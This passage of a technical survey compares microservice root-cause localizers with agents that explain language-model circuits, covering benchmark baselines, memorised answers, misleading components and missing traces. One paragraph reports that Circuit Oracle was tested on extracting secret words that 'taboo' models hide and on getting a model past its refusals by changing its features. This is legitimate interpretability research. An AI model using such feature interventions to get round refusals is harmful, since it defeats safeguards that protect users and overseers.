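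Probe prompting automates this comparison. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them with similar wording. A program measures how each feature responds, and fixed rules assign it one of four roles. A feature may detect a specific word, detect a family of related words, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because the rules use explicit thresholds, a researcher can see why a feature belongs to its supernode. Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds by trial and error on a few circuits and didn't test how much the results depend on them.

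In the Dallas graph, the program placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A human annotation of the same prompt used only 21 features, in five supernodes. To test whether the larger groups were useful, the researchers suppressed the supernodes from a prompt about another state, such as Indiana, strengthened those from a prompt about Texas, and checked whether the model then named Austin. It did for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 when the Texas supernodes came from the human annotation. In both cases, the program supplied the supernodes for the other state because nobody had annotated those graphs by hand.

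The controls are the most useful part of this experiment. Random features, equal in number and drawn from the same layers, never produced the swap. Taking the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, worked for at most 6 of the 49 states. The pattern held across all 2,450 possible swaps between states:

| Features changed | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Labelled supernodes | 72.8% |
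| Most influential features, with the same total influence | 4.2% |
| Random features from the same layers | 0.7% |

For each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of supernodes at various strengths and counted the swap as a success if any of them worked. The random control used three sets of features and a similar search over strengths. The extra attempts gave the labelled supernodes an advantage, but are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The method succeeded less often on other subjects, with rates of 77.8% for swaps between fictional characters and their authors, 41.7% for products and company founders, and 18.9% for paintings and painters.

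In three of the four subjects, changing random features weakened the original answer more than changing the labelled ones did. So if an agent suppresses a feature and the model stops giving its usual answer, that is weak evidence that the feature represents what its label suggests. Making the model give a specific different answer is stronger evidence, because that is much less likely to happen by accident.

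### Circuit Oracle: moving through the graph

Circuit Oracle takes a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and looks for the answer in the attribution graph. Its agents read the graph through tool calls and use multi-hop traversal, following connections over several steps. On the Dallas graph, an agent might start at "Austin", look up its strongest inputs, choose the Texas feature, look up that feature's inputs, and arrive at "Dallas".

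The system needs no additional training. For each type of task, Tan and colleagues supply a "skill", a set of written instructions with suitable tools. One tool changes the strength of a transcoder feature, so an agent can test an idea as well as read the graph. Skills resemble the operating procedures that Flow-of-Action gives agents diagnosing software failures.

Tan and colleagues tested Circuit Oracle on three tasks meant to stand in for real safety work. The first is to find spurious features in a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. A spurious feature happens to accompany the right answer without being a good reason for it. The second task is to uncover information that a model holds but has learned not to state. It uses "taboo" models, which give hints about a secret word. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tests a different agent on the same kind of problem, using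 20 versions of Gemma-2-9b-it with secret words such as "ship" and "clock", and prompts like "Could I have a hint, please?" The third task is to get a model past its refusals by intervening on its features.

On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or outperformed task-specific methods that don't use the attribution graph. This suggests that a general agent with a graph can compete with specialised tools. It doesn't show that following edges helped, because the agent may also benefit from its general knowledge or from being able to change features. A more direct test would be to give the same agent the same tools and list of features without the edges.

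### Explaining components that someone else has located

HyVE and the agent built by Haklay and colleagues begin at a later stage. Each receives a circuit, here a list of attention heads and MLPs that contribute to a task, and has to work out what each component does. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. The software equivalent would be to start with a list of the services involved in a failure and work out what each one did.

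HyVE studies one component at a time. It plans an observation, writes Python code to carry it out and summarises the result. It then forms a hypothesis, for example that an attention head calculates the running share of tokens that are "x". Next, it designs an intervention to test the hypothesis and specifies in advance which results would support or refute it. If the hypothesis fails the test, HyVE forms another, using a record of the rejected one. It sees the list of standard role names only after it has examined every component, so the names can't shape its hypotheses. Finally, it describes how the components work together and infers what task the circuit performs.

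Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models, mostly on small artificial networks with known circuits, but also on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. On the Llama circuit, HyVE explained 8 of the 10 components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, it got 6 right and 3 partly right. Across the experiments, the stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. More of the failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run, or hypotheses that the agent never resolved.

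Haklay and colleagues' agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, has a smaller set of ready-made tools. The logit lens converts the network's state at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token, which is roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and copies a component's output from one run into the other. For instance, copying from a prompt about Oakland into the Dallas prompt would show whether that component affects the choice between Sacramento and Austin. The agent can also look at attention patterns, which show the tokens a head draws information from. Someone reading an ordinary attribution graph can't examine these patterns, because the graph takes them as given.

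In each round, the agent reviews its latest results, writes three to five possible explanations and chooses the next experiments. On average, it used 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components with similar functions, using only the written descriptions and existing evidence. A simpler version, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and had to answer at once, performed about as well.

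Both agents work through a list of components they are given, and neither traverses an attribution graph or searches for the circuit itself. Haklay and colleagues assume that this list is correct. If the earlier search missed a component, the agents' explanations will leave it out.

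## Do high benchmark scores show that these tools work?

Papers that introduce these tools usually report good scores. But a good score is evidence of skill only if a much simpler method does worse on the same test and the tool had no prior access to the answers. Software researchers checked the first condition in 2025 and found that several popular benchmarks did not meet it. A 2026 study of circuit agents encountered problems with both conditions.

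### A localizer that only counts alerts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimpleRCA, a deliberately crude tool for finding the faulty service. It gives a service an alert when one of its metrics climbs above a limit based on past values, when its slower requests take about three times as long as usual, or when its logs contain unusually many words such as "ERROR" and "FAIL". SimpleRCA treats the service with the most alerts as the most likely root cause and ignores which services call which. It is meant to test the datasets, not to diagnose real outages.

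They ran it on eleven public datasets and compared its Top@1 with that of a strong published method, usually one by the dataset's creators.

| Dataset | Published method | Its Top@1 | SimpleRCA's Top@1 | Cases with clear symptoms only in the broken service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nezha, Train Ticket | Nezha | 0.87 | 0.93 | 93% |
| Nezha, Online Boutique | Nezha | 0.93 | 0.91 | 91% |
| Eadro, Train Ticket | Eadro | 0.99 | 0.81 | 75% |
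| Eadro, Social Network | Eadro | 0.97 | 0.83 | 50% |
| AIOps-2021 | ART | 0.72 | 0.63 | 63% |
| RE2, Online Boutique | BARO | 0.14 | 0.47 | 59% |
| RE2, Sock Shop | BARO | 0.14 | 0.24 | 60% |
| RE2, Train Ticket | BARO | 0.67 | 0.80 | 67% |
| RE3, Online Boutique | BARO | 0.00 | 0.30 | 30% |
| RE3, Sock Shop | BARO | 0.00 | 0.83 | 83% |
| RE3, Train Ticket | BARO | 0.50 | 0.83 | 83% |

RE2 and RE3 are two parts of the benchmark by Pham and colleagues. AIOps-2021 comes from a competition, and ART is a learned model from 2024.

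SimpleRCA beat the published method on seven of the eleven datasets and came within 0.1 of it on two more. It clearly lost only on the two Eadro datasets. Eadro is a trained model, and Fang and colleagues attribute most of its lead to its training and test cases containing much the same patterns.

Six of the seven wins came against BARO, which was at a disadvantage because it reads only metrics, while SimpleRCA also reads traces and logs. RE3 consists of bugs in the services' code, which Pham and colleagues identify mainly from error reports in the logs. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran the released code of ten published methods and several simpler ones and reproduced SimpleRCA's scores on RE2 and RE3. They note that the metric part of SimpleRCA's code for this benchmark builds on BARO's ranking, so the traces and logs probably explain much of the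 gap.

In 158 of the 180 RE2 cases from Online Boutique and Sock Shop, BARO ranked the disk activity of the application's database first, whatever the fault. The true cause was usually second or third.

In the same audit, the causal method CIRCA scored well above SimpleRCA on two of RE2's systems, with 0.67 on Online Boutique and 0.78 on Sock Shop, but it did worse on Train Ticket, with 0.54. The case against the benchmark still holds, because another crude rule, a detector with fixed thresholds written for a different benchmark, beat CIRCA on all three systems, with 0.73, 0.94 and 0.79.

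### Three fault patterns

To find out why such rules were enough, Fang and colleagues sorted 737 cases from the eleven datasets by where clear symptoms appeared. They called a symptom clear if a relevant metric or the number of errors in the logs passed a set limit, such as twice its normal average.

In the first pattern, which made up 68% of the cases, only the broken service has clear symptoms. In the small online shop, inventory's memory use would climb while cart and the frontend ran normally. In the second pattern (18%), no service has clear symptoms, as might happen if the leak were too slow to matter. In the third (14%), another service has stronger symptoms than the broken one. For example, cart might become very slow while inventory's metrics barely changed.

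The first two patterns account for 86% of the cases. In most of these, the service with the most obvious symptoms was the faulty one, and in the rest there was little for any localizer to find. Only the third pattern tests whether a localizer can tell a cause from its effects.

The table's last column gives the share of cases with the first pattern. In six of the eleven datasets, this share matches SimpleRCA's Top@1 to two decimal places. The share explains the scores well, but the match isn't independent evidence, because the sorting rule and SimpleRCA both check whether services cross simple thresholds.

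Faults also had little chance to spread in the test systems. In RE2's Train Ticket data, requests reached only 27 of 69 services. In seven of the datasets that Fang and colleagues examined, no request went more than three calls deep. Nezha's version of Train Ticket received about one request every eight seconds.

### A harder benchmark

Fang and colleagues then built a new benchmark on a version of Train Ticket with 50 services. Their load generator simulates customers booking tickets in many different ways, so the requests reach 42 services and go up to seven calls deep. They injected 31 types of fault with randomly chosen settings, from crashed containers to wrong return values in the code, and redeployed the whole system after each one. They kept only the cases customers would have noticed, where requests failed significantly more often or became much slower.

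Of 9,152 injections, 84.4% had no such effect, which left 1,430 cases covering 25 types of fault. Almost none of the initial attempts to overload a processor or fill memory worked, because mild stress changed nothing and the operating system shut down the program causing severe stress. Many of the code faults were in functions that no simulated customer used. Since so many injections had no effect, it is less surprising that 18% of the older cases had no clear symptoms anywhere.

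Eleven published methods averaged a Top@1 of 0.21 on the new cases.

| Method | Top@1 | Top@5 |
|---|---|---|
| MicroRCA | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| BARO | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| MicroDig | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| MicroHECL | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| **SimpleRCA** | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| CausalRCA | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| ShapleyIQ | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Eadro* | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| DiagFusion* | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| MicroRank | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Nezha | 0.04 | 0.08 |
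| ART* | 0.04 | 0.10 |

*Trained on 80% of the cases and tested on the rest.

SimpleRCA beat every published method on Top@5, the share of cases in which a true cause is among the first five suspects (here, out of 50 services). When the fault was an aborted web request, for example, it ranked the right service first in only 13% of cases but in the top five in 93%. The broken service usually raised many alerts, but other services often raised more.

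SimpleRCA's low Top@1 shows that counting alerts was no longer enough to name the cause in the new cases. Fang and colleagues also take it as confirmation that these cases need the causal reasoning that advanced methods are meant to provide, but the scores don't support this, because the advanced methods did little better. The best of them led SimpleRCA by 0.09, and CausalRCA scored below SimpleRCA while taking more than 15 minutes to analyse eight minutes of data. BARO, which scores each metric separately and ignores the calls between services, came within 0.01 of the top score.

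Low scores also don't show that a better method could solve these cases, because nobody measured how well an expert would do with the same telemetry. Almost every method scored close to zero on faults that shifted a service's clock or returned random network addresses, and some of the hardest cases involved unmonitored components.

### What one test system leaves open

All 1,430 cases come from Train Ticket. The new benchmark also differs from the older ones in its load, faults and telemetry, so we can't tell how much of the drop in scores comes from how faults spread. Some methods' scores didn't drop. BARO's 0.36 is higher than its score on four of the six RE2 and RE3 datasets, which were supposed to be easier.

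A tool's overall score also depends on the benchmark's mix of faults. ShapleyIQ was nearly perfect on delayed web requests but scored only 0.22 overall, and it might have come first if the benchmark had included more delays. The mix depends on how many places there were to inject each type of fault and on which injections customers would notice, not on how often such faults occur in real companies.

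Hu and colleagues compared published methods in pairs on three families of benchmarks, each covering several applications or traffic scenarios. In 7 of 23 pairs, the method with the better average lost on at least one application or scenario. This happened in 6 of the 8 pairs where the average lead was smaller than its standard deviation across systems, but in only 1 of the 15 where it was larger. A benchmark with one system provides no such standard deviation, so it can't show whether MicroRCA's lead of 0.01 over BARO would hold on other systems.

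Even on a single system, a score can depend on details that few readers would think to check. RE1, an earlier part of Pham and colleagues' benchmark, includes raw and condensed versions of the metrics for each Sock Shop and Train Ticket case. On Sock Shop, CIRCA scored 32 percentage points higher than RCD with the condensed version and 10 points lower with the raw one. A worse problem arose when a newer version of a software library made CausalRCA fail without an error message and return the metrics in the order of the input file's columns. The benchmark scored this list like any other diagnosis, although CausalRCA had not used the telemetry.

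Scores for explanations of neural network features have a similar weakness. Usually one language model writes the explanation and another rates it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) varied this procedure on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and found that the choice of procedure was the main source of variation in scores. A difference between two papers' scores may therefore reflect how each team did the rating more than it reflects the features.

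### Checking an agent against published circuits

Circuit researchers have no collection of 1,430 cases with known causes, so Haklay and colleagues tested whether their Claude Opus 4.1 agent would reach the published explanations of six circuits. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components and came from small or older models, such as GPT-2 Small and LLaMA-7B. The best known supplies the name "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Others complete acronyms, compare years, or keep track of which object is in which box. GPT-5 graded the results by matching each of the agent's explanations to one of the published roles.

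The agent's scores looked competitive, although it usually didn't match the experts perfectly. But Claude did about as well with a one-shot prompt, without choosing any experiments. The agent did choose sensible experiments. For example, it wrote new sentences about companies instead of people to test whether an attention head responded to grammar or specifically to names. The score didn't reflect this work because it covered only the final explanation.

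At least one of the six tests may also have been very easy. In the circuit that compares years, the published analysis assigns one role to all four MLPs and the other to all eight attention heads. Each component's type is available to the agent, so a rule that assigned roles by type alone would get every component right without an experiment. Similarly, SimpleRCA could find a broken service without information about how the services were connected. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with the one-shot prompt, but not with a rule like this.

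Claude also knew some of the answers. The researchers asked it to describe the circuit for the Mary and John sentences from memory, without experiments or web access. The answer they print gives the correct role for 16 of the circuit's 18 heads, along with two wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, recalled parts of the circuit as well, so it may also have drawn on memory. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during the experiments it never mentioned recognising the task and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. It also made mistakes, even though it could have recited most of the published answer.

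Prior knowledge can help a model score well even if it doesn't recall the published answer. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, it said it didn't know the circuit. It then worked out from a single example how such a circuit would have to operate, and its guess broadly matched the published account. A simple task can be done in only a limited number of plausible ways, so a well-informed guess can earn a good score.

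To test whether the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results for the Mary and John circuit with shuffled ones. Both systems' scores changed little until shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore not simply reciting the published answer. The results at lower noise levels don't show whether it filled the gaps from memory or recognised real patterns despite the noise.

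Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might behave more regularly on the sentences used in the original study, but the label is at least too broad.

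The circuit that tracks objects in boxes raised similar doubts. The published analysis describes 40 of its heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Across 500 examples, only 12 of these heads gave the correct object the most attention more than half of the time, and one head gave it the most attention in only 2% of examples. A head could still contribute in other ways, but the description clearly doesn't fit all 40 equally well. An agent that described some of them more accurately than the published analysis would have lost points. Partly for this reason, Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to rate groups of heads without human explanations.

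### Baselines and prior knowledge

Before crediting a tool with skill, researchers in both fields should run a trivial method on the same cases and find out what the tool already knew. SimpleRCA shows how much the first check can reveal, and Claude's memory of a published circuit shows why the second is necessary. However, the problems in the two studies are not quite the same.

In the software benchmarks, the answer key is reliable at least about which service the researchers broke, but most cases were too easy or contained too little evidence. Harder cases alone would not fix the circuit study, because its answer key consists of experts' interpretations. When the agent disagrees with the experts, the agent may be wrong, the experts may be wrong, or both descriptions may be partly right.

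The baselines also test different things. SimpleRCA replaces a sophisticated method with a few rules, and its success shows that the cases were easy. The one-shot prompt uses the same powerful model as the agent and much the same kinds of evidence, so its success shows that choosing experiments added little to the score, but not that the task was easy. Birardi and Paulo's control, which changed the most influential features regardless of their labels, is a closer parallel to SimpleRCA. It rarely worked, which makes their result for labelled features more convincing.

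Prior knowledge is easier to control in older localizers, because researchers decide which failures to train them on. They can't do this with a model like Claude, which was trained on much of the published literature and may recognise a problem without reporting it. The same risk probably applies to agents that diagnose software failures, since the answers to several public benchmarks are online, although neither study tested this. Software researchers can avoid it fairly easily by injecting unpublished faults. This is harder with a new circuit, because someone must first establish the right explanation. The shuffling test should work in both fields, because an agent that still names the right service after someone scrambles the telemetry didn't get the answer from the telemetry.

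## Why do these tools blame the wrong component?

Even a tool that bases its answer on telemetry can blame the wrong service. It mostly has data on which measurements changed and when, and in several ordinary situations that data can make a healthy service look like the cause. A circuit auditor has the advantage of being able to experiment on the neural network, but it can still mistake a component whose activity merely accompanies the answer for the cause.

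### How a healthy service comes to look guilty

The most obvious symptom often appears in a different component from the fault. *MetaRCA* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop in which a slow product database raises the response time of the order service that calls it. A time limit can exaggerate this effect. Suppose the cart service stops waiting for the inventory service after one second. If inventory's usual response time rises from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, inventory has slowed by about a fifth, but cart's error rate jumps from near zero to nearly 100%. A localizer that ranks services by how far their metrics moved from normal will probably blame cart, unless inventory's response time is normally very steady.

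Two services can also slow down together because of a shared cause. Suppose the frontend and inventory run on the same machine, and a backup job takes up most of its disk capacity. If nobody records the disk activity, a program that looks for statistical links may conclude that one service slowed the other. MetaRCA's causal graph can include links between a service and its machine. When the system learns from past failures, it also discards statistical links that contradict the known dependencies between services. That should remove a false link between the frontend and inventory, which never call each other directly. MetaRCA named the right service 29 percentage points more often than the best of five earlier methods. But it also draws on failure reports and a language model's knowledge, so it is unclear how much discarding those links helped.

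Programs that learn causal arrows from the data can reverse them. The Granger method treats one metric as a cause of another if its past values help predict the other's future values. Suppose the monitoring program reports cart's response time every second but reports inventory's as an average over the past minute. Cart's numbers will jump first, and the arrow may wrongly point from cart to inventory. Short recordings can also suggest links that don't exist. If inventory's memory use and the number of visitors both climb during the same ten minutes, the data contain little to show that they are unrelated.

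Searching many metrics can itself cause errors. Suppose each healthy metric has a 1% chance of looking abnormal by accident, independently of the others. With 38 metrics, there is a 32% chance that at least one will. With 212, the chance is 88%. A program that tests pairs of metrics for links runs far more tests, since 212 metrics form 22,366 pairs. At the same 1% error rate, about 224 unrelated pairs would appear linked.

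### Twenty-one methods against a random guess

Pham's thesis includes a large test of how much these problems matter, which Pham and two colleagues first published in 2024. In one part, the researchers tested nine causal discovery methods, which are programs that learn arrows from data. They used simulated systems of 10 or 50 metrics so that they would know the true arrows. They scored each method from 0 to 1, accounting for both false arrows and missed ones.

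With default settings, no method scored above 0.54, largely because the methods often confused cause with effect. On one set of ten-metric systems, a method called FCI scored 0.50, but it would have scored 0.76 if the direction of each causal link hadn't counted. On similar systems with 50 metrics, its score fell to 0.31. Longer recordings usually helped, but an outage leaves little time to collect them. In another set of simulations, FCI's score doubled from 0.25 to 0.50 when the data grew from about two minutes to about an hour.

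The other part tested 21 root cause methods, using simulations and 425 faults injected into running copies of Online Boutique, Sock Shop and Train Ticket. The researchers included a method that picks suspects at random, and they believe they were the first to do so. The score, Avg@5, averages how often the true cause ranks first, in the top two, and so on up to the top five. With ten metrics, a random ranking has a 10% chance of putting the true cause first and a 50% chance of putting it in the top five, so it scores 0.30 on average.

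The table shows some of the results. The scores for the two running systems are averages over five types of fault.

| Method | RCD's simulator, 10 metrics | CIRCA's simulator, 10 metrics | Online Boutique | Train Ticket | Train Ticket, failure time one minute late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.07 | – |
| PC with PageRank | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| CausalRCA | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.25 | – |
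| RCD | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| CIRCA | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| N-Sigma | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| BARO | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

PC is perhaps the best-known causal discovery method, and here PageRank uses the graph PC learns to rank the possible causes. This combination barely beat random guessing on the running systems. Most of the other methods that learn a full graph and then walk over it did little better, although RUN averaged 0.48 on Online Boutique. The two best methods, BARO and N-Sigma, learn no graph. Pham designed BARO, which is a reason for some caution, but N-Sigma is older and did nearly as well when it was given the exact time the failure began.

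When N-Sigma and CIRCA received an alarm time that was one minute late, their scores on Train Ticket fell below that of a random guess. BARO, which is designed to tolerate a late alarm, was almost unaffected.

Scores on simulated data poorly predicted scores on running systems, and sometimes even scores on other simulated data. RCD did very well on data from its own simulator and slightly worse than chance on data from CIRCA's, while BARO did the reverse. RCD's simulator creates a fault by changing how likely a metric is to take each of a few values, so a fault need not produce any unusually high reading. CIRCA's simulator briefly disturbs a metric, which is closer to the sudden jumps that BARO detects. A good score on simulated data may therefore show only that the method's assumptions about faults match the simulator's.

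Injected faults are a simplification, but a small test on real failures supported the same conclusion. Pham ran several methods on ten failures from a large internet provider's production system. BARO ranked the true cause first in seven of them, CIRCA in two and RCD in one.

### Components that carry the answer without producing it

Some of these problems shouldn't affect attribution graphs. A program calculates each edge from the transcoder's weights and the activity on one prompt, so two unrelated features can't become linked just because both rose during the same ten minutes. A more likely mistake is to assume that a component helps produce the answer because its activity contains information about the answer.

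Khan and colleagues tested for this mistake when they ran HyVE on Llama-3-8B. The model's task was to complete sums such as "12+30+45=". Earlier research had identified a circuit for this task, and Khan and colleagues selected ten components to explain. Five are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. The other five are MLPs and attention heads in later layers. Four of these make little difference to the answer, but the researchers included them because they look important under the logit lens, which shows which tokens a component's output would promote.

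The researchers worked out the correct descriptions themselves, with experiments on 99 sums that the model got right. For the five later components, the logit lens and removal gave very different impressions:

| Component | How often the logit lens ranked the correct answer highly | Model's accuracy without the component |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 20 | 5% (top five) | 74% |
| MLP in layer 29 | 39% (top five) | 100% |
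| MLP in layer 31 | 57% (top five) | 99% |
| Attention head in layer 26 | 39% (top three) | 100% |
| Attention head in layer 28 | 45% (top three) | 100% |

The MLP in layer 20 was the only one of the five components that clearly mattered, but it had the weakest signal. It seems to prepare information that later steps use, and that information doesn't yet look like an answer. The MLP in layer 31 had the strongest signal, but it promoted the three original numbers and the sums of pairs almost as much as the correct total, which an auditor that checked only the correct total would have missed.

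Three people rated the explanations that HyVE produced with each of three language models.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Khan and colleagues found that Gemini often treated logit lens signals, or signals related to a token's position, as causes. This is surprising because Gemini's explanations had received the best ratings on the artificial networks in the same study. The test covered only ten components from one circuit, so it can't establish how the models rank in general. But it does show that an agent can make this mistake even when it has tools for removing components, as all three models did.

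### Graphs that change with the settings

An edge in an attribution graph can also appear or disappear without any change in the model, because the pruning thresholds are arbitrary. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each graph with nine combinations of thresholds, using 50 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two versions of the same graph shared 33% of their combined edges on Gemma and 35% on Llama. Parekh chose combinations that cut different parts of the graph, so some disagreement was inevitable.

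In a separate test with three settings, the looser settings kept every edge that the stricter ones did. Only 2.5% of the edges appeared in all three graphs, mainly because the strictest graph was so small, and 73% appeared in just one.

Suppose a graph for the Dallas prompt has an edge from Texas to "Austin" at every setting, but an edge from a feature for cowboys only at the loosest setting. The model performed the same computation each time. The cowboy edge is weak evidence about how the model found its answer, because another researcher with equally reasonable settings would have published an explanation without it. It could still be real. In the test with three settings, edges that appeared in two of the three graphs carried 45% of the total influence, so leaving out every unstable edge would discard a large share of the influence.

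A stable edge isn't necessarily important either. The correlation between an edge's stability and the estimated effect of removing it was only 0.29. But the nodes on stable edges did matter as a group. When Parekh copied the activity of all of them from a prompt with a different answer, the output moved toward that answer by 19.4 on average. Copying the activity of the same number of random nodes moved it by 6.8, and copying that of nodes chosen to have similar influence moved it by 1.6.

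The choice of transcoder also affects the graph, because it determines the nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared several designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, partly by replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features rather than starting at an error node. Three designs scored between 0.577 and 0.617, so about 40% of the influence in each started at error nodes. Their completeness scores, which measure how much of the nodes' input the graph accounts for, were also close, at 0.889 to 0.902. But two transcoders with similar scores can still divide the computation into different features and steps.

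*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a transcoder that reproduced a tiny network's output perfectly but through different steps. The researchers built the network to combine its inputs in two steps, but the cross-layer transcoder they trained on it connected the inputs directly to the result and skipped the intermediate step. Training encourages such shortcuts because it penalises active features. Once an early feature is active, writing to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature in the middle adds more.

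The paper also presents preliminary evidence from real language models. When Gemma-2-2B completed a well-known software licence, a graph built with cross-layer transcoders suggested that the model was reciting memorised text. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer suggested that general features for lists of verbs also contributed. The researchers couldn't determine which was right. An auditor that reads only one of these graphs can't see that they disagree.

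Even the random starting point of training can matter. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the network's state at a layer rather than an MLP's output. Li trained several on the same model from different starting points and translated graphs from one to another. Much of each graph was lost, mostly because features active in one autoencoder fell just below the cutoff in the other.

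### What an intervention settles

Blaming the wrong component may matter little, because an auditor can test any suspect by removing it. In Llama-3-8B, removal cleared the four misleading components of blame.

However, removing a component only tests whether the model needs it for these prompts while everything else is working. It doesn't reveal what the component does, and accuracy may drop only because the change disrupted the network, as Birardi and Paulo showed with random features.

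Replacing a component's activity can provide better evidence than removing the component. In Llama-3-8B, removing one attention head cut accuracy on sums to 19%, which shows that the head matters. Khan and colleagues then replaced the head's activity with its activity from a sum that had a different first number. In 98% of cases, the model gave the correct answer for the new first number, which is strong evidence that the head carries that number.

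The third number shows how backups can hide a component's importance. Three attention heads can carry it, and each becomes more important when the others are missing:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The main head | 75% |
| The first backup only | 98% |
| The main head and the first backup | 41% |
| The main head and both backups | 12% |

Removing the second backup alone caused no drop in accuracy, so an auditor that tested one component at a time would conclude that this backup played no part. Backups can also weaken the more specific test. When the researchers replaced the main head's activity with activity from a sum that had a different third number, the model switched to the answer for that sum in only 2% of cases, probably because the backups still carried the original number.

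Service systems can mislead engineers in the same way. If the cart service uses stored stock counts whenever the inventory service fails to respond, the shop may run normally for a while after someone switches inventory off. An engineer could then wrongly conclude that cart never uses inventory.

An attribution graph may not show what happens when a feature is removed. Li removed single features from the autoencoder at one layer and checked which features were active at the next. The main autoencoders in the study kept only the 16 or 32 strongest features at each token. On five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The usual graph doesn't show these changes because it is built on the assumption that the same features stay active.

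On one pair, the graph's typical error in predicting the next layer was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li reduced the error to 0.121 by selecting the strongest features again after applying the predicted changes. But the corrected predictions gave less accurate estimates of how the model's choice of verb would change than the original predictions did. Rerunning the model was also faster than using the corrected graph for the numbers of interventions Li timed. An auditor should therefore run the intervention and look at the model's output instead of relying on the graph's prediction.

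HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the second backup head by following up a failed prediction. It first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number, but removing the head had no effect. It then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with the other two. Accuracy fell sharply, as the new hypothesis predicted.

Claude had only ten components to consider, which form 120 groups of three, but 1,000 features form about 166 million. Each intervention takes little compute, but an auditor can't test every combination, so it needs a reason to suspect particular components, such as several heads that attend to the same number. If removing a component on its own has no effect, the auditor should report that result without concluding that the component plays no part.

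## What happens when the graph leaves out the cause?

An intervention can rule out the wrong component, but someone has to think of testing the right one, which is hard if the graph doesn't contain it. Service graphs omit services and calls that nobody recorded. Attribution graphs leave out several things by design, and their error nodes measure only some of what is missing.

### How calls disappear from traces

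A service appears in a trace only if someone has added code that records its spans. *TORAI* (2026) calls services without traces blind spots, and points out that engineers may not have time to instrument everything because large systems mix many programming languages and change constantly. Even the standard test systems have blind spots. According to Pham, 4 of the 11 services in Online Boutique, 37 of the 64 in Train Ticket and all 11 in Sock Shop produce no traces by default.

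Companies also throw records away to save storage and processing time. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) examines how requests move through Meta's services. *Microservice Architecture of Meta* (Tiwari, 2024), a summary of that study, reports that many recorded branches end early because of sampling, dropped records, rate limits or missing instrumentation. The losses are mostly of calls deep in the tree, and in some groups of traces up to 80% of the calls beyond a certain depth left no record. This is a problem for any localizer that looks for the last faulty service in a chain.

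The best public measurements use traces that Alibaba released from its own services in 2021 and 2022. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, analysed all 20 million traces from 2021 and a 12-hour period from 2022. At least one whole call was missing from 35% of the 2021 traces and 11% of the 2022 traces. At least one record lacked the name of the calling or called service in 94% of the 2021 traces and 67% of the 2022 traces.

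Alibaba's identifiers reveal some missing calls because they encode each call's position in the tree. Call 0.2 leads to call 0.2.1, which leads to 0.2.1.1. If a trace contains the first and last of these but not the middle one, a record is missing, and the neighbouring records often show which two services it connected. A call lost from the end of a branch leaves no such gap, so the true rates of missing calls are probably higher than the measured ones. Software that simply follows Alibaba's published format builds trees of the wrong size and shape from incomplete traces, without reporting an error.

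A request's trace identifier can also get lost inside a service that is working properly. Suppose the shop's cart service puts each stock check in a queue, and a separate worker picks it up and calls inventory. If the queue passes on the task without the identifier, the worker still calls inventory and the customer still gets a page. But the tracing software starts a new trace for that call, so the call no longer appears to belong to any customer's request. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one break of this kind in 673 of 1,133 services behind a large short-video platform. Ordinary tests don't catch these breaks because the program still works correctly.

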